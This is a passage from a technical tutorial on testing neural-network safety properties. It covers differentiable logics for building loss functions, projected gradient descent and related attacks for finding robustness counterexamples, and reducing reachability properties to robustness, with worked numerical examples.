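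Including both rivals in the gradient can help a search. Suppose the input is a single number x between −0.45 and 0.45, the search starts at 0, and the scores are y0 = 2.0, y1 = 1.5 + x and y2 = 0.3 − 4x. The minimum rule uses only the gradient from the closer rival, y1, so the search moves right and gets stuck at x = 0.45, where y1 is only 1.95. With DL2's product, the search moves left because y2 changes four times as fast as y1, and it finds a violation at x = −0.425, where y2 equals y0.

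But the two pulls can also cancel. If y1 = 1.5 + x and y2 = 1.5 − x, and x ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the product is 0.25 − x². Its slope is zero at x = 0, so a search that starts there doesn't move, even though both ends of the range are violations. A search that followed either rival alone would reach a violation.

### Why the search uses the negation

The property in the three-score example, "y0 > y1 and y0 > y2", holds, so its DL2 loss is zero and stays zero until y1 or y2 reaches y0. Searching for a violation by increasing this loss therefore gives no gradient to follow. On the small network, the loss of y0 > y1 is likewise zero wherever the network predicts class 0, including at the reference input.

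The loss of the negation, max(y0 − y1, 0), does have a slope there. At (0.3, 0.1) the loss is 0.4 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so lowering it moves the input to the right, towards the violations. Fischer and colleagues therefore search for counterexamples by minimising the loss of the negated property. Under the minimum and maximum rules, it makes no difference whether the search uses the property or its negation, because raising the value of one is the same as lowering the value of the other. In the three-score example, the property has the value max(−0.5, −1.7) = −0.5 and its negation has the value 0.5.

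### What a good translation needs

A translation should take its "true" value exactly when the formula is satisfied. Every part of the formula should also receive a useful gradient, so that if one part of an "and" improves, the value of the whole improves too. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed a smooth version of the signal temporal logic rules in 2020, call this property shadow-lifting. The result also shouldn't depend on bracketing, because "(A or B) or C" means the same as "A or (B or C)".

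It would also be convenient if "A and A" had the same value as A, a property called idempotence. But no operation can combine idempotence with shadow-lifting and independence from brackets. Varnai and Dimarogonas published a proof of this. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, reported that the proof did not carry over to their more general language, but there is a short argument for any operation that strictly increases in both of its parts. Let c be the value of "a and b". Then

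a and c = a and (a and b) = (a and a) and b = a and b.

Since "a and b" equals "a and c" and the operation is strictly increasing, b must equal c. The same argument with the two sides swapped gives a = c, so a = b, and the operation cannot exist for two different values.

The table shows which rules fail which demand, based mainly on the proofs of Affeldt and colleagues.

| Rules | "True" only when satisfied | Gradient for every part | Brackets don't matter | "A and A" equals A |
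|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | yes, apart from ties | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Product logic | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz logic | no | no | yes | no |
| Smooth signal temporal logic | yes, apart from ties | yes | no | yes |

The smooth rules for signal temporal logic replace the minimum with a weighted average that gives the most weight to the smallest value. In the three-score example they give 0.60 when ν, the parameter that controls the sharpness of the weighting, is 1. The result depends on how the values are grouped. For three rivals with gaps of 1, 2 and 3, combining 1 and 2 first gives 1.62, and combining 2 and 3 first gives 1.28. A compiler that built the formula two parts at a time would therefore produce different losses for equivalent formulas. Varnai and Dimarogonas avoid this problem by defining a single operation on the whole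 list, which gives 1.42.

The second demand needs care when the formula describes a violation, because Affeldt and colleagues prove shadow-lifting only for "and", while a search for a change of class mostly uses "or". A direct check shows that DL2's product for "or" meets the demand, since each rival's slope is the product of the other gaps and stays positive until some rival catches up. The slope can still be tiny or huge. With ten classes there are nine gaps, so each slope is 0.1⁸, or one hundred-millionth, if every gap is 0.1, and a hundred million if every gap is 10. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) lists DL2 among the logics whose gradients can vanish.

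Ślusarz and colleagues add a demand about "for every input". In ordinary logic, "for every x, A and B" means the same as "for every x, A, and for every x, B". Among the logics they compare, only the one that uses minimum and maximum gives both statements the same numerical value. Under the minimum rule, a tester can therefore search for each rival class separately and keep the lowest result, which equals the lowest value of the combined loss if each search finds its own minimum. DL2's product does not preserve this equality. If one input has gaps 0.5 and 1.7 and another has 1.7 and 0.5, the product is 0.85 at both, but the product of the two smallest gaps is 0.25.

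### What the machine-checked proofs found

Affeldt and colleagues wrote six differentiable logics in a common language and checked their properties in Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. This exposed errors in earlier work, including their own. By analogy with other fuzzy logics, they had wrongly assumed that Yager logic, a generalisation of Łukasiewicz logic, was sound, meaning that a formula with the value "true" really is true. They had also extended fuzzy logic with comparison rules without proving that the results stay between 0 and 1. The published proof of shadow-lifting for smooth signal temporal logic covered only one of two cases, and they supplied the other.

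Soundness means that every formula whose value counts as true is in fact true. If only plus infinity counted as true in signal temporal logic, this would hold vacuously, because no comparison of two finite numbers ever reaches that value. Affeldt and colleagues therefore count every value of zero or above as true, following the usual sign convention, and prove soundness for formulas without negation.

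Soundness also doesn't guarantee that every true formula gets the value "true". In an example from Ślusarz and colleagues, the fuzzy comparison rule gives the false formula "5 ≤ 3" a truth degree of 0.75 and its true negation only 0.25. A tester therefore can't treat a high fuzzy value as a sign that the formula holds.

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) extended the work in Rocq (formerly Coq) in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. They proved that the smooth conjunction of signal temporal logic approaches the minimum as ν grows, so adjusting ν shifts the balance between good gradients and good logical properties. They also gave DL2 its first formal proof system. None of the logics they studied met every requirement, but they named DL2 and product logic as the most promising for combining useful gradients with established proof theory.

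### Soft minimum and maximum

Quantitative linear logic gives up idempotence and keeps the other logical laws of minimum and maximum as far as it can. It replaces the two operations with smooth versions:

soft minimum, for "or": −(1/p)·log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

soft maximum, for "and": (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

The number p is called the hardness. As p grows, the operations approach the ordinary minimum and maximum. In the three-score example, the soft minimum is 0.24 at p = 1, and 77% of the gradient goes to the closer rival and 23% to the other. At p = 3, the soft minimum is 0.49 and the split is 97% to 3%. The way the parts are grouped doesn't change the result, because combining a third part only adds one more exponential inside the logarithm.

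These rules don't meet the requirement for an exact "true" value. The soft minimum is always below the real one, by up to log(n)/p for n parts. If both gaps are 0.3 and p = 1, the soft minimum is −0.39, which looks like a violation although the network still gives the correct class. With nine rival classes, the error at p = 1 can reach 2.2. A tester who searches with this loss should therefore check any apparent counterexample against the original formula.

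Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, proved what the values of this loss mean. Their starting point is linear logic, which treats statements as resources that a proof uses up, so that having A twice differs from having it once. In their version each proof has a number, its validity, which the proof rules compute from the numbers of the starting statements. The provability of a formula is the highest validity that any proof of it achieves. Their theorem, for a fixed input and any hardness p, is

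e^(−loss of the formula) = provability of the formula.

For the three scores at p = 1, "y0 ≤ y1" has provability e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and "y0 ≤ y2" has provability e^(−1.7) = 0.183. A proof of the "or" combines a proof of each part and adds their values, giving 0.789. This is e^(−0.24), as the theorem requires. A lower loss therefore always means a higher provability, and intermediate values also have a meaning.

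The theorem covers formulas that contain "and", "or", "not" and "for every" over a finite list, such as the classes, but not "for every" over a continuous set of inputs. The search has to supply the input, and the theorem applies only to that input. The theorem also assumes that the network's outputs and the labels have fixed numerical values, and that the proof system has an extra rule, MIX*, to handle values of zero and infinity. It does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the lowest loss, and a high loss at one input shows nothing about the rest of the perturbation set.

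DL2 has a theorem that the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. Capucci and colleagues criticise it because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. This objection is fair for training, where the loss covers many inputs and has to be balanced against other goals, but it has less force in a search for counterexamples. On the small network, the DL2 loss of "y0 ≤ y1" is exactly zero at every point with x1 ≥ 0.5, so a search can stop when the loss reaches zero.

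They also derive a yes-or-no version of their result, which counts a formula as satisfied when its provability is above zero. That threshold is too low for testing robustness because e^(−loss) is positive for every finite loss, so any formula that only compares finite scores would pass. A threshold of 1, which corresponds to a loss of zero, separates violations from other inputs when used with the ordinary minimum and maximum.

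### Strict inequalities

The conditions a < b and a ≤ b differ only when a equals b, a case that gradient methods handle badly. DL2 translates a < b as "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". The penalty for the second condition is a fixed ξ if the two numbers are equal and zero otherwise. This penalty makes the theorem true, but it has no slope, so it can't guide a search.

The small network's negated property, y0 ≤ y1, needs no penalty. If the tester accepts ties, the postcondition becomes y0 ≥ y1 and its negation y0 < y1. The property with ties allowed holds at ε = 0.5, yet the loss of its negation is only 0.0002 at (0.4999, 0). This loss can get arbitrarily close to zero without any violation in the box, and it jumps to ξ at the tie itself. A tester who stops when the loss falls below a small tolerance would report a counterexample that doesn't exist.

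The minimum and maximum rules give a < b and a ≤ b the same value, a − b, so at a tie both have the value 0, although only a ≤ b is true. Negation makes this worse. Affeldt and colleagues point out that "3 = 3" and its negation both have the value 0, since −0 is 0, so both are true if zero counts as true. Removing zero from the allowed values would leave a gap where the function has no derivative. It is simpler to keep the smooth loss for the search and apply the exact formula, with its strict inequalities, to whatever the search finds.

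### Parts measured in different units

Fischer and colleagues consider the formula "if z is within ε of x, then the score of class y exceeds δ". The DL2 loss of its negation is

max(0, distance − ε) + max(0, score − δ).

The distance might be in units of pixel brightness and the score in the network's own units, so one term can be much larger than the other. A gradient method then tends to reduce one term greedily and neglect the other.

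The small network shows the effect at ε = 0.4, where the property holds. Along the line x2 = 0, to the right of the reference input, the loss of the negation is max(0, x1 − 0.4) + max(0, 1 − 2·x1). Its lowest point is x1 = 0.5, which is outside the box. Dividing both scores by 10 changes none of the network's answers, but the second term becomes max(0, 0.1 − 0.2·x1) and the lowest point moves to x1 = 0.4, which is inside the box but still in class 0. Changing only the scale of the scores therefore changes which condition the search fails to meet.

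Fischer and colleagues solve this by taking such conditions out of the loss. If the inputs that satisfy a condition form a convex set, and the nearest point in that set is quick to compute, as with a box, a ball or a line segment, the search minimises only the rest of the loss and moves to the nearest point in the set after each step. This removes the problem for the usual precondition of local robustness, leaving only comparisons between scores.

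A postcondition can still mix units. Suppose a controller violates its property if it turns by more than 5 degrees or climbs by more than 100 feet. Under the minimum rule, switching from feet to metres can change which part is smaller, and therefore which part the search works on. DL2 avoids this for "or" by multiplying the terms, so a change of unit scales the whole product by a constant and leaves the direction of its gradient unchanged. Units still matter for DL2's "and", which is a sum, because rescaling one term changes its weight relative to the others.

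Flinkow and colleagues use units to argue for quantitative linear logic. Scores are quantities that people normally combine by adding, so a loss built from scores should stay in the same units. DL2 breaks this rule whenever it mixes connectives. For "A and (B or C)", it adds a score difference to a product of two score differences, so doubling every score doubles one term and quadruples the other. The soft minimum and maximum stay in the units of the score, although doubling the scores still changes how the gradient is split, just as doubling p does. None of these logics determines how many degrees of turn are as serious as a foot of climb, so the tester has to choose that scale, for example by dividing each quantity by its largest acceptable deviation.

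### Compiling one specification with Vehicle

Writing the loss by hand creates the same risk as negating a property by hand, because the loss and the verifier's query may describe different properties. Vehicle reduces this risk by compiling one specification into loss functions, queries for verifiers and code for interactive theorem provers. Ślusarz and colleagues added several differentiable logics to Vehicle, and users can switch between them without rewriting the property. Capucci and colleagues show that users can also define quantitative linear logic in Vehicle's own language in about twenty lines.

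One example is a robustness property for images of handwritten digits. It requires the correct class to score at least as high as every other class under every small perturbation that leaves a valid image, so ties satisfy the property.

"Every class" includes the correct class, and comparing its score with itself always contributes a zero. Because of this zero, the compiled loss with the soft maximum at p = 1 is, for any scores, exactly cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. For the three scores, the loss of the condition on the output is log(e^0 + e^(−0.5) + e^(−1.7)) = 0.58. Softmax gives class 0 a probability of 0.56, and minus the logarithm of that probability is also 0.58. Unlike DL2's loss, this loss has a slope even where the property holds, so a search can look for violations by increasing it.

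The compiler can expand "every class" into a finite list of comparisons, but "every perturbation" ranges over infinitely many images, so a search algorithm has to choose the perturbations at which to evaluate the loss.

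## Searching for a violation with projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient of a loss at the current input to choose the next one. For local robustness, the loss can be the margin, and the goal is to lower it to zero or below without leaving the perturbation set.

### From one step to many

PGD grew out of a single-step method. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs. If each input may change by at most ε, the score rises most when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the rise is ε·m·n. For an image of 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 19.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.7.

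A network isn't linear, but close to any one input its loss usually behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore computes

x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss at x)

for a loss that rises as the true class loses ground. The sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, the method made a linear classifier wrong on 99.9% of test images and a small neural network wrong on 89.4%. For a linear classifier with two classes it is exact, because no other change in the box does more damage. One such classifier, which told 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on the altered ones.

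*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best change, and reports that several smaller steps within the same ε work better. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified this repeated version as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from random points in the box. They tested it on a network they had trained to classify small colour photographs and resist attacks. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A tester who used only FGSM would have overestimated the share of robust images by at least ten percentage points.

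### The algorithm on the small network

To test local robustness, PGD repeats these steps:

1. Start at a random point x in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the margin m(x). If it is zero or below, stop and report x.
3. Compute the gradient g of the margin with respect to the input.
4. Take a step of size α: u = x − α·sign(g).
5. Replace u with the nearest point of the perturbation set, call that point x, and go back to step 2.
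6. If K steps bring no violation, start again from a new random point. After N failed starts, report "unknown".

We run the search on the small network with ε = 0.6 and α = 0.15, starting from (0.1, 0.05). Both units are positive at that point, so the margin is 1 − 2·x1 and its gradient is (−2, 0). Each step adds 0.15 to x1 and leaves x2 unchanged.

| Steps taken | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.8 |
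| 1 | (0.25, 0.05) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.05) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.55, 0.05) | −0.1 |

The third step reaches a violation. Projection changed nothing here, because no step left the box.

Projection does matter when the search starts from (−0.1, 0.3), where only h1 is positive and each step raises both inputs. Two steps lead to (0.2, 0.6), where the margin is 0.2. The third leads to (0.35, 0.75), where the margin is −0.1, but that point is outside the box, so projection moves it to (0.35, 0.6). There the margin is 0.05 and the network still answers class 0. The fourth step ends at (0.5, 0.6), which violates the property. If the search tested points before projecting them, it would have stopped one step too early, with an input that the property doesn't cover.

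The search never moves from the reference input (0, 0), because both units are at the corner of ReLU, where software conventionally sets the slope to zero. The gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, which sets the step. The search also gets stuck wherever neither unit is positive, which is the left-hand quarter of the box. From anywhere else, it reaches a violation in at most seven steps. One random start therefore fails with probability 1/4, and five independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

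The flat part is a quarter of the box for every ε, so the figure is the same at ε = 0.51. At that ε, a hundred random points miss the thin strip of violations about 37% of the time. Five PGD starts need at most 35 gradient evaluations.

### Projection for three distance measures

If distance means the largest change to any coordinate of the input, projection moves each coordinate separately to the nearest value between x̂ᵢ − ε and x̂ᵢ + ε, where x̂ is the reference input. Limits such as "no pixel below 0" only narrow these ranges. Other distance measures need a different projection and a different step. As Croce and Hein (2021) describe in *Mind the Box*, the usual step is the one that, of all steps of a given size, would improve the loss most if the loss were linear.

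The table applies this to a perturbation set of radius 0.6 around (0, 0). The last column assumes that the margin falls by 3 for each unit x1 rises and by 1 for each unit x2 falls.

| Distance | Projection | (0.8, 0.3) moves to | Step of size α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | limit each change to ε | (0.6, 0.3) | α·(1, −1) |
| Euclidean | shrink all changes by the same factor | (0.56, 0.21) | α·(0.95, −0.32) |
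| Sum of changes | shorten all changes by the same amount, stopping at zero | (0.55, 0.05) | α·(1, 0) |

In the last row, the changes add up to 1.1, which is 0.5 too much, so each loses 0.25. With many inputs, some changes reach zero before the sum is small enough, so a program has to sort the changes to find how much to subtract. This takes time proportional to d·log d for d inputs, which is still fast. The step for this distance is less convenient because it changes only the input with the steepest slope. An image has thousands of inputs, so practical attacks change many of the steepest ones at once.

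Domain limits also complicate projection when the sum of the changes is limited, because applying the two limits one after the other can miss the nearest permitted point. Suppose both inputs must stay between 0 and 1, the reference input is (0.5, 0.9), the changes may add up to at most 0.4, and a step has led to (0.9, 1.3). Projecting for the sum first gives (0.7, 1.1), and applying the domain limits then gives (0.7, 1.0), which uses only 0.3 of the allowed 0.4. The nearest permitted point is (0.8, 1.0), which uses all of it.

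Earlier attacks projected in two stages like this, and Croce and Hein show that doing so keeps the search from reaching part of the perturbation set. They give an exact projection that takes essentially no longer to compute, and it improved almost every attack they tried. The problem is largest when perturbations are measured by the sum of changes, because the usual radius for that measure on colour photographs is 12, much larger than the usual 0.5 for Euclidean distance.

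### Margin or cross-entropy

Many PGD attacks raise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, instead of lowering the margin. With two classes, both give the same sign step, because cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−margin)), which rises exactly when the margin falls. With more classes, the steps can differ, because the cross-entropy gradient includes every rival class, weighted by its probability, while the margin gradient includes only the highest-scoring rival.

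Cross-entropy has a weakness when the network is very confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + the sum over rivals i of p_i·∇z_i,

where z are the scores, p the probabilities and y the true class. As p_y approaches 1, every term approaches zero. Suppose we multiply both scores of the small network by 1,000, which changes none of its answers. At (0.1, 0.05) the scores are then 1,000 and 200, and the probability of class 1 is about e^(−800), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero and the search stays where it is. The margin's gradient is (−2000, 0), which has the same signs as before, so the search proceeds exactly as in the table.

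Small gradients are also a problem when the search steps along the raw gradient instead of its sign. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines an evaluation in which PGD succeeded on over 32% of inputs with the margin but only 8.5% with cross-entropy. It attributes the gap to making each step proportional to the gradient, whose size can vary by several orders of magnitude for cross-entropy but usually varies by no more than one for the margin. Using the sign would have removed this difference in step size.

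The margin tends to do better than cross-entropy even with sign steps. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The most successful standard version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin. They also proposed a third loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores so that rescaling the scores doesn't change it. For scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, this gives 0.5/1.7 = 0.29. This loss left an average accuracy of 50.5%, almost the same as the margin, but on individual models the margin was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better.

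Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the margin and cross-entropy losses worked about equally well on most models, and they recommend starting with the margin. The margin also suits property testing because it measures how far the search is from a violation.

### Step size and number of steps

A fixed step size of about ε/10 is common, and there must be at least enough steps to cross the box, which is 2ε wide. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on handwritten digits, so no pixel could move by more than 0.4 in a box 0.6 wide. A search that started near one side of the box therefore could not reach the other side. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered their hardened digit network's accuracy under attack from 93.2% to 91.8%.

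Large steps cross the box quickly but can jump over a small region of violations. Suppose a network with one input has the margin |x − 0.3| − 0.01, so the violations lie between 0.29 and 0.31. From x = 0 at ε = 0.6, FGSM jumps to 0.6. PGD with a step of 0.2 moves to 0.2, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.2 forever. Halving the step at 0.2 moves the search to 0.3, which is a violation.

Auto-PGD, also from Croce and Hein, automates this halving. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset steps, which are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 for a budget of 100 steps. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. It also uses momentum, which carries part of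 the previous move into the next one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites earlier findings that momentum steadies the direction of the steps and makes attacks more effective.

With the margin as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 37 of the 43 models. Its average gain over the most successful fixed-step version was only about one percentage point, less than the gain from replacing cross-entropy with the margin. Its main advantage is that the tester needs to choose only the number of steps. It is still used as part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) includes the same halving rule in its description of AutoAttack.

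A simpler alternative fixes the schedule in advance. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes one in which the step size falls smoothly from 2ε to zero. Gowal and colleagues usually start with a step size of 0.1 and divide it by ten halfway through and again after three quarters of the steps. They also replace the sign of the gradient with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each input according to its recent gradients. They found Adam the most consistent choice and the least sensitive to the step size, although the sign worked better on some networks with activations that flatten out. In their experience, the common recipe of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step size of ε/10 was not the best setting for any model, so they advise tuning the settings for each one.

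### Random starts

A random start avoids the zero gradient at the small network's reference input, and several starts give the search more chances to avoid a poor local minimum. According to *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), PGD was the only attack of its time to use random starts.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. Yet in their tests on digits, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, more than increasing the steps from 40 to 100 did. With 100 steps and 20 starts, accuracy was 89.3%. Restarts can matter even when the losses are similar, because a small difference in loss is enough to decide whether an input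 with a margin near zero is a violation.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts per input also raised PGD's success rate on two newer kinds of network, vision transformers and models that link images to text, across four datasets.

Adding starts or steps requires more gradient evaluations, and no formula gives the best balance between them. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then adding as many starts as computing time allows.

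### One run per rival class

The margin depends only on the closest rival, so minimizing it can lead a search away from the only violations. In the earlier example, with scores y0 = 2.0, y1 = 1.5 + x and y2 = 0.3 − 4x for x between −0.45 and 0.45, the violations are all at the far left of the interval. A search that minimizes the margin moves left only if it starts below −0.24, where y2 is the closer rival. This happens for 23% of random starts, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 41% of the time. Two runs, one for each rival, always find a violation here, because the run that lowers y0 − y2 moves left from any starting point.

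Gowal and colleagues call this approach MultiTargeted. They prove that it always finds the worst input for a linear classifier and a convex perturbation set if it runs at least once for each rival class. They also generated a million random three-class linear classifiers. When a violation existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.2% of the time, and 92.4% of the time when only one of the two rivals could overtake the true class. More robust networks tend to have fewer such rivals, so MultiTargeted's advantage grows as violations become harder to find.

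The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened network for colour photographs to 44.0%, the best result on that network's public leaderboard at the time. On their digit network, it lowered accuracy to 88.4%, but carefully tuned ordinary PGD lowered it slightly further, to 88.2%.

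Running the search once per rival is practical with ten classes. With 1,000 classes it takes 999 runs, so a tester would normally run the search only for the few rivals with the highest scores at the reference input. The small network has only one rival, so the two approaches are identical there.

### Searches in parallel

Each step of a search depends on the previous one, but searches from different starting points are independent, so a graphics processor can run many of them in one batch. A batch of 100 searches of ten steps each requires 1,000 gradients, computed in only ten rounds. For small networks, a large batch can take little longer than a single search, but memory limits the batch size for very large networks.

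Current verification tools differ in when they run the search. Ladner and colleagues describe Agate, a tool in the 2026 competition that runs an attack and a proof attempt at the same time, and NNV, which tries a fixed number of simulated inputs before attempting a proof. Starting with a quick search makes sense because finding a violation makes a proof attempt unnecessary, and a failed search takes little time.

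### L-BFGS-B

L-BFGS-B is an older optimisation method that accepts lower and upper limits for every input. It estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and uses the estimate to choose the direction and length of each step, so the tester doesn't have to set a step size. Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS to find the first adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues agreed that it finds them reliably, but thought it took too much computation to run repeatedly during training.

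L-BFGS-B suits smooth functions with few inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so there is no curvature within a piece for L-BFGS-B to estimate, and the method is harder than PGD to run on large batches. It also can't leave the flat quarter of the small network, where the gradient is zero.

SobolBox, the sampling tool from the 2026 competition, spreads its samples evenly over the box and uses L-BFGS-B to improve the most promising ones. The even spread reduces the risk that every start lies in a flat region. The tool treats the network as a black box, so it needs no access to the weights. Without gradients, though, a program has to estimate each slope by changing one input slightly and running the network again. This is fast for the five inputs of an aircraft controller but slow for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image.

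### Conditions that are hard to project onto

PGD needs a quick way to find the nearest permitted input, which some preconditions make difficult. Suppose the small network's second input always equals the square of its first. Projecting onto the curve x2 = x1² then means solving a cubic equation. For conditions that involve another network's output, there is usually no formula for the nearest point. The alternative is to put the condition back into the loss, for example by adding |x2 − x1²|.

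CGDTest does this for logical conditions in general. Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues (2023), in *CGDTest*, convert the tester's condition into a loss that is zero when the condition holds, with the same rules for "and" and "or" as DL2. The search starts at random and repeats

x ← x − α·(gradient of the condition's loss + gradient of the classification loss)

until the network gives the chosen wrong class and the condition's loss is zero. A little added noise helps it to leave local minima. The tester can also accept inputs whose condition loss is merely small, but such an input may not meet the precondition. The two gradients may also differ greatly in size, and Nagisetty and colleagues suggest giving each its own weight.

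The comparison of CGDTest with other tools used three conditions. The first was an ordinary box with ε = 0.2. The second, "disguised", required the original class to have the second-highest score. The third, "flow", allowed small local distortions of the image. PAR2 measures a tool's performance as the seconds it takes to reach a result, or twice the 600-second limit if it reaches none, so lower is better.

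| Condition | CGDTest | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 18,476 | 17,459 (AutoAttack) |
| Disguised | 143,011 | 606,400 (Crown-IBP, a verifier) |
| Flow | 45,171 | 761,187 (a genetic algorithm) |

On the box, where projection is easy, CGDTest came third, behind AutoAttack and one other gradient attack. It led by a wide margin only on conditions that none of the other gradient attacks could accept, so the table is stronger evidence for the value of a flexible input language than for a better search. The disguised condition also sets no limit on the distance from the original image, so an input that meets it may look nothing like that image.

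Nagisetty and colleagues also tested a classifier of offensive tweets, allowing changes only to names of people and places. CGDTest succeeded on 73% of 100 tweets, compared with 74% for the best specialised text attack, and had a slightly better PAR2 score.

CGDTest did less well in an outside comparison, the 2022 verification competition, where it came fifth of 11 tools. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) credits it with 101 violations, while the best tool found 228. The report also lists 41 incorrect results for CGDTest, far more than for any other tool, and notes that it often reported UNSAT (no violation exists) when other tools had found counterexamples. Nothing in the published algorithm can prove that a property holds, and it returns "incomplete" when time runs out, which is the right answer for a falsifier. Fifth place is therefore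 poor evidence of how well CGDTest searches, because three quarters of the 405 results credited to it were UNSAT verdicts.

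## Recasting other safety properties as robustness

Libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox implement PGD and many other attacks, but these attacks search only for a change in a classifier's answer. Many safety properties require something else. A reachability property requires a network's outputs to stay within a given region, for example by limiting the speed that a car's controller can request. A differential property compares two networks, for example by requiring a compressed network to agree with the original. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) shows how to rewrite such properties as robustness properties, so that existing attacks can test them. The paper's tool, DNNF, does this automatically.

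The rewriting, called a reduction, builds a new classifier around the original network. This classifier assigns class 1 to counterexamples to the original property and class 0 to all other inputs, so an attack that changes the classifier's output from 0 to 1 has found a counterexample.

### Building the new classifier

Take the small network with ε = 0.6 and the reachability property that y1 stays below 0.9 throughout the box. The reduction has five steps:

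1. Negate the property and put it in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of inequalities joined by "and". Here there is one alternative: x1 and x2 lie between −0.6 and 0.6, and y1 ≥ 0.9.
2. Make a separate problem for each alternative, and write each inequality as a weighted sum that is at most some constant. For example, y1 ≥ 0.9 becomes −y1 ≤ −0.9.
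3. Add a layer in front of the network that maps the unit cube, where every number z lies between 0 and 1, to the input box. For an input with limits l and u it computes x = l + (u − l)·z, which here is x = −0.6 + 1.2·z.
4. Add two layers after the network. The first has one ReLU unit per remaining inequality, which computes how far that inequality is from being true, here ReLU(0.9 − y1). The second outputs two scores: the sum s of these units, and the constant 0.
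5. Test whether class 0 has the higher score, meaning s > 0, for every z in the unit cube.

The last step is to test local robustness with the centre of the cube as the reference input and ε = 0.5. At the centre, x is (0, 0) and s is 0.9. At z = (0.9, 0.5), x is (0.48, 0), y1 is 0.96 and s is 0, so (0.48, 0) is a counterexample to the original property.

The front layer also puts all inputs on one scale, so a step of 0.1 in z moves each input by a tenth of its range. This helps when one input is a distance of tens of thousands of feet and another is an angle.

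If the precondition isn't a box, the front layer covers the smallest box around it and the remaining input conditions go into the score. Suppose the small network's inputs must also satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5. At (0.6, 0), y1 is 1.2, but s is 0.1 because the inputs add up to 0.6, so this point isn't a counterexample. At (0.6, −0.6), s is 0. The search has to meet the extra condition by lowering the score, whereas projection would have guaranteed it. The 2021 paper's version of DNNF accepts only boxes and unions of boxes, although the algorithm covers the general case.

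For inequalities joined by "and", the score s is the same as the DL2 loss. For inequalities joined by "or", the reduction searches for each alternative separately instead of multiplying their losses as DL2 does. The reduction therefore produces nine problems for ordinary robustness with ten classes, one for each rival class, as MultiTargeted does.

Since s is never negative and the other score is always 0, every violation of the new property is a tie. An attack program that gives ties to the lower-numbered class, as in Wurm's convention, would never report a violation. Shriver and colleagues therefore count a violation whenever the first score is less than or equal to the second.

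### The equivalence theorem

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds if and only if all the new robustness properties hold. The proof combines three facts. An input is a counterexample exactly when it satisfies at least one alternative of the negated property. The front layer can produce every input that satisfies that alternative. s is zero exactly when all the alternative's inequalities hold. A tester recovers the counterexample by passing z through the front layer.

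Because the theorem holds in both directions, verifiers can use the reduction too. *DNNV* (2021) describes a companion tool that translates properties into the form each verifier accepts, such as local robustness for MIPVerify and reachability for Reluplex. According to DNNV's documentation, the reachability version differs only in the last step, which requires the single output s to be positive.

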